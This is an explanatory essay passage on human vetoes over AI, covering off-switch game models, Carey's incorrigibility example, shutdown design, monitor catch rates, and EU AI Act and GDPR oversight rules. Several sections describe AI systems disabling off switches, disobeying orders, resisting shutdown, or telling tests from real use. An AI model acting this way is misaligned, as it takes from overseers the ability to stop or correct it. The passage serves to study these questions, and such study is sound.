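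### Choices about aims

Some vetoes express what a person wants rather than correct a factual error. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who is confident that a bedridden but alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. She must defer to him even if she is sure he is choosing wrongly. His refusal counts because the body is his, even if the doctor knows more about medicine.

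The manager who does not want a second shop has the same kind of authority, so it would be wrong to judge her veto by the profit she gave up.

This argument applies only to people who are entitled to set the aim. A bail judge is supposed to apply the law's aims, so disliking the defendant is no reason to override a recommendation. People can also be wrong about the facts their aims depend on, and *ARCHES* warns that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors. People can often state their aims before the AI starts work, but they may not know what they want until they see a proposal.

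### Insurance against rare, very large losses

A veto that wastes a little time every week may be worthwhile if it occasionally prevents a catastrophe. The formula for V already includes high stakes, but past cases may contain no catastrophe from which to estimate the benefit. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing the AI before release may also miss dangerous capabilities.

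Suppose an AI that controls a chemical plant has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and that a human veto costs $50,000 a year in delays. If the overseer would stop half of these accidents, the veto saves $100,000 a year on average. But in 499 years out of 500 there would be no accident to stop, so the plant's accounts would show only the cost of the veto.

The insurance argument can also defend a useless precaution, since a long period without accidents is no evidence against one. In this example, the overseer must have at least a 25% chance of stopping the accident for the veto to be worth its cost. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the veto would cost $50,000 a year and save about $27,000. Under the insurance argument, the veto doesn't have to succeed often, but the overseer still has to recognise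 the disaster when it comes.

### The off-switch game

Insurance against an AI with the wrong goal also requires that the AI let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to allow this. A machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards.

In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. She knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot is unsure. Switching off is worth zero.

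Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot therefore does better by its own standard if it does not disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person decides rationally and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

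Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability m, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9(1 − m) − 0.5m = 0.9 − 1.4m.

Waiting is better than acting only if m is below about 0.36, because the gain from waiting is 0.5 − 1.4m. This gain is V with e = 0.1, B = 5, C = 1, h = 1 − m and f = m. The robot makes the same calculation as an organisation deciding whether a veto improves results, and it reaches the same answer.

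The robot therefore has less reason to wait as its actions become more reliable. In the table, a good action is still worth +1 and a bad one −5.

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.5% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and it loses if the person might stop it. If the person's decision is unrelated to the action's worth, waiting is never better than the robot's best other option, just as an overseer with h = f never improves on the better of accepting everything and rejecting everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

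In another model, a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version, she would wrongly stop 27% of the good actions in the example but allow only 0.7% of the bad ones. Waiting would then be worth about 0.65, so the robot should wait despite her many false vetoes. This assumption favours the off switch. Real overseers may be more careful with a command that obviously deletes a database, but a very harmful error can look routine.

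### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person has all the relevant information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They prove that if the person has no useful information that the AI lacks, the AI can achieve the best possible result without ever waiting for her. If the AI has no useful information that she lacks, it can achieve the best possible result by always waiting. Whether deference is worthwhile therefore depends on private information, as does whether a veto can improve on an AI that already uses its own information well.

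When a person and an AI each know something the other does not, even a perfectly rational person may not get a veto every time. In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
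|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is +1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to +1.75. The AI sometimes runs the wrong code under this policy, but that mistake loses only 1.

A better solution is for the AI to tell the user which code it has. She can then approve only matching code, which raises the average to +2 and lets her keep the veto in every case. She could equally tell the AI which version she has and let it decide. But Garber and colleagues also show that allowing a limited exchange of messages, or giving the person more information, sometimes makes it best for the AI to defer less often.

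### The cost of obedience

A veto that always takes effect, like guaranteed obedience, can lead to worse outcomes when people make mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of her orders. They prove that if she sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by inferring her preferences and occasionally disobeying. In the long run, the best robot follows an order only when the order is right.

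That result depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. In simulations, robots whose models omitted some of the things the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. For example, an agent whose model includes only speed and cost may treat an order to use a slower computer as a mistake, when the user wants to keep private data off the faster one. Irrelevant extra features caused much less trouble, because the robot could learn to ignore them and was more obedient in the meantime.

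Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot first obeys some orders and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each order. If it often finds none, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now.

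The broader objection to both models is that they require a machine that is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem. *The Off-Switch Game* itself mentions another weakness. A robot with other ways to learn what people want might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such alternatives as a third condition on the result, alongside a suitably uncertain machine and a person whose decisions are informative enough.

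In an example from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), there is a 10% chance that a sign error has given the robot the wrong goal. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the faulty robot takes an action that causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that it should continue. If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the person can achieve an average of +0.9.

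Even an automatic switch fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that theorems about well-designed machines are no substitute for a working shutdown button. This conclusion is the strongest case for a stop that does not depend on the AI's agreement, because people need the stop most when the AI's reasoning has gone wrong.

### Stopping one output and stopping the system

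The off-switch game has only one action, so vetoing the action is the same as switching off the machine. In practice, these are different powers. A physician can reject one prescription while the AI continues to write others, and a hospital can withdraw the AI without identifying which of its prescriptions are wrong.

Withdrawing a system requires evidence about its overall performance, which people can often obtain even when they judge single cases poorly. Suppose an overseer objects to 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of good ones. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the overseer objects to about 1,050 in 10,000. If 5% are wrong, the number rises to about 1,250. Chance would seldom move the count by more than about 60, so the increase is a clear warning. But if blocking a good output does as much harm as releasing a wrong one, letting each objection block an output would make results worse at either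 error rate. The organisation could instead record objections without blocking anything, and investigate when they become more common.

This works only if the overseer's readiness to object stays fairly steady, and tired overseers may object less just as errors increase. Patients' reports can also help. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders an AI to be retrained based on such reports.

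Shutting down a system also stops all its good outputs. If the AI's error rate has risen from 1% to 5%, but the staff who would replace it make errors in 10% of cases, withdrawing it could do more harm than leaving it running. A shutdown also requires the hospital to have staff who can still do the work. A shutdown prompted by a pattern of errors comes too late to prevent the first irreversible error, so a veto over single actions remains useful where one action can do permanent harm.

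An advanced AI might also resist the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's definition of what designers should aim for, which is an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The condition about causing matters because a system with a large reward for shutting down might just shut down and be useless. Vetoes over single outputs do not guarantee any of this, since an AI could accept the rejection of a prescription and still resist being withdrawn.

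### What European law requires

European law requires both powers for some systems. The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

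- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions, for example in law enforcement. Bauer notes that Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained, competent staff with enough authority.

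These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices or machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

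*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, made it harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by adding an employee who approves everything. A lender had refused a woman, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

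According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, an article by the law firm Bristows, the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people do not have to invoke it. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses the role of the finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Lenders' right to reject a score therefore did not make the decision human when they hardly ever used it.

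A lender could respond badly to this ruling by telling staff with no private information to override more scores, just to create a record of human involvement. It would be better to accept that the decision is automated, establish that one of the exceptions applies, and give applicants a real chance to contest it. Similarly, the EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

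### Whether the law assumes too much

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to detect anomalies and override outputs, but it sets no minimum catch rate. A company could give its overseers a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, and they could still miss most errors. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) accept that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. But they point out that it assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, when in practice they have often done so badly. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) finds that the two laws do not adequately address the quality of oversight.

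Green argues that such rules can do harm. Governments often permit a controversial algorithm on condition that a person reviews its decisions. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". If the reviewers cannot find the errors, the condition gives the public a false sense of security and makes a faulty system look acceptable. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision, so the policy creates what Elish calls a crumple zone. Teodorescu and colleagues note that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a person is involved, which increases the danger.

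Green proposes that agencies justify algorithms before using them, not that they leave decisions to algorithms. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. The main drawback is delay, which matters if the existing human decisions are worse, since a bail court that uses no algorithm doesn't have to provide the same evidence.

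Defenders of human oversight reply that institutions can make it effective. The EDPS (2026) says in a checklist for human intervention that results depend heavily on how an organisation designs and supports oversight, and it asks for stricter arrangements where risks are higher. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need enough time and resources and clear responsibilities. The case of the hotline screeners in Allegheny County, who had training and access to the original records, supports this reply.

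Green would also accept oversight that an agency had shown to work, so the two positions differ mainly on whether a government may adopt a system first and improve the oversight later. Testing the oversight first, as Green proposes, is safer where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, because an agency can plant errors before adoption to see whether overseers catch them.

However, more time and training will not help an overseer whose only evidence is a report from an AI that understands the task far better. The system's provider could fully meet a duty to include an override button without enabling anyone to use it well. Regulators could still require independent checks on the results and a reliable way to withdraw the system, neither of which depends on one person recognising each error in time.
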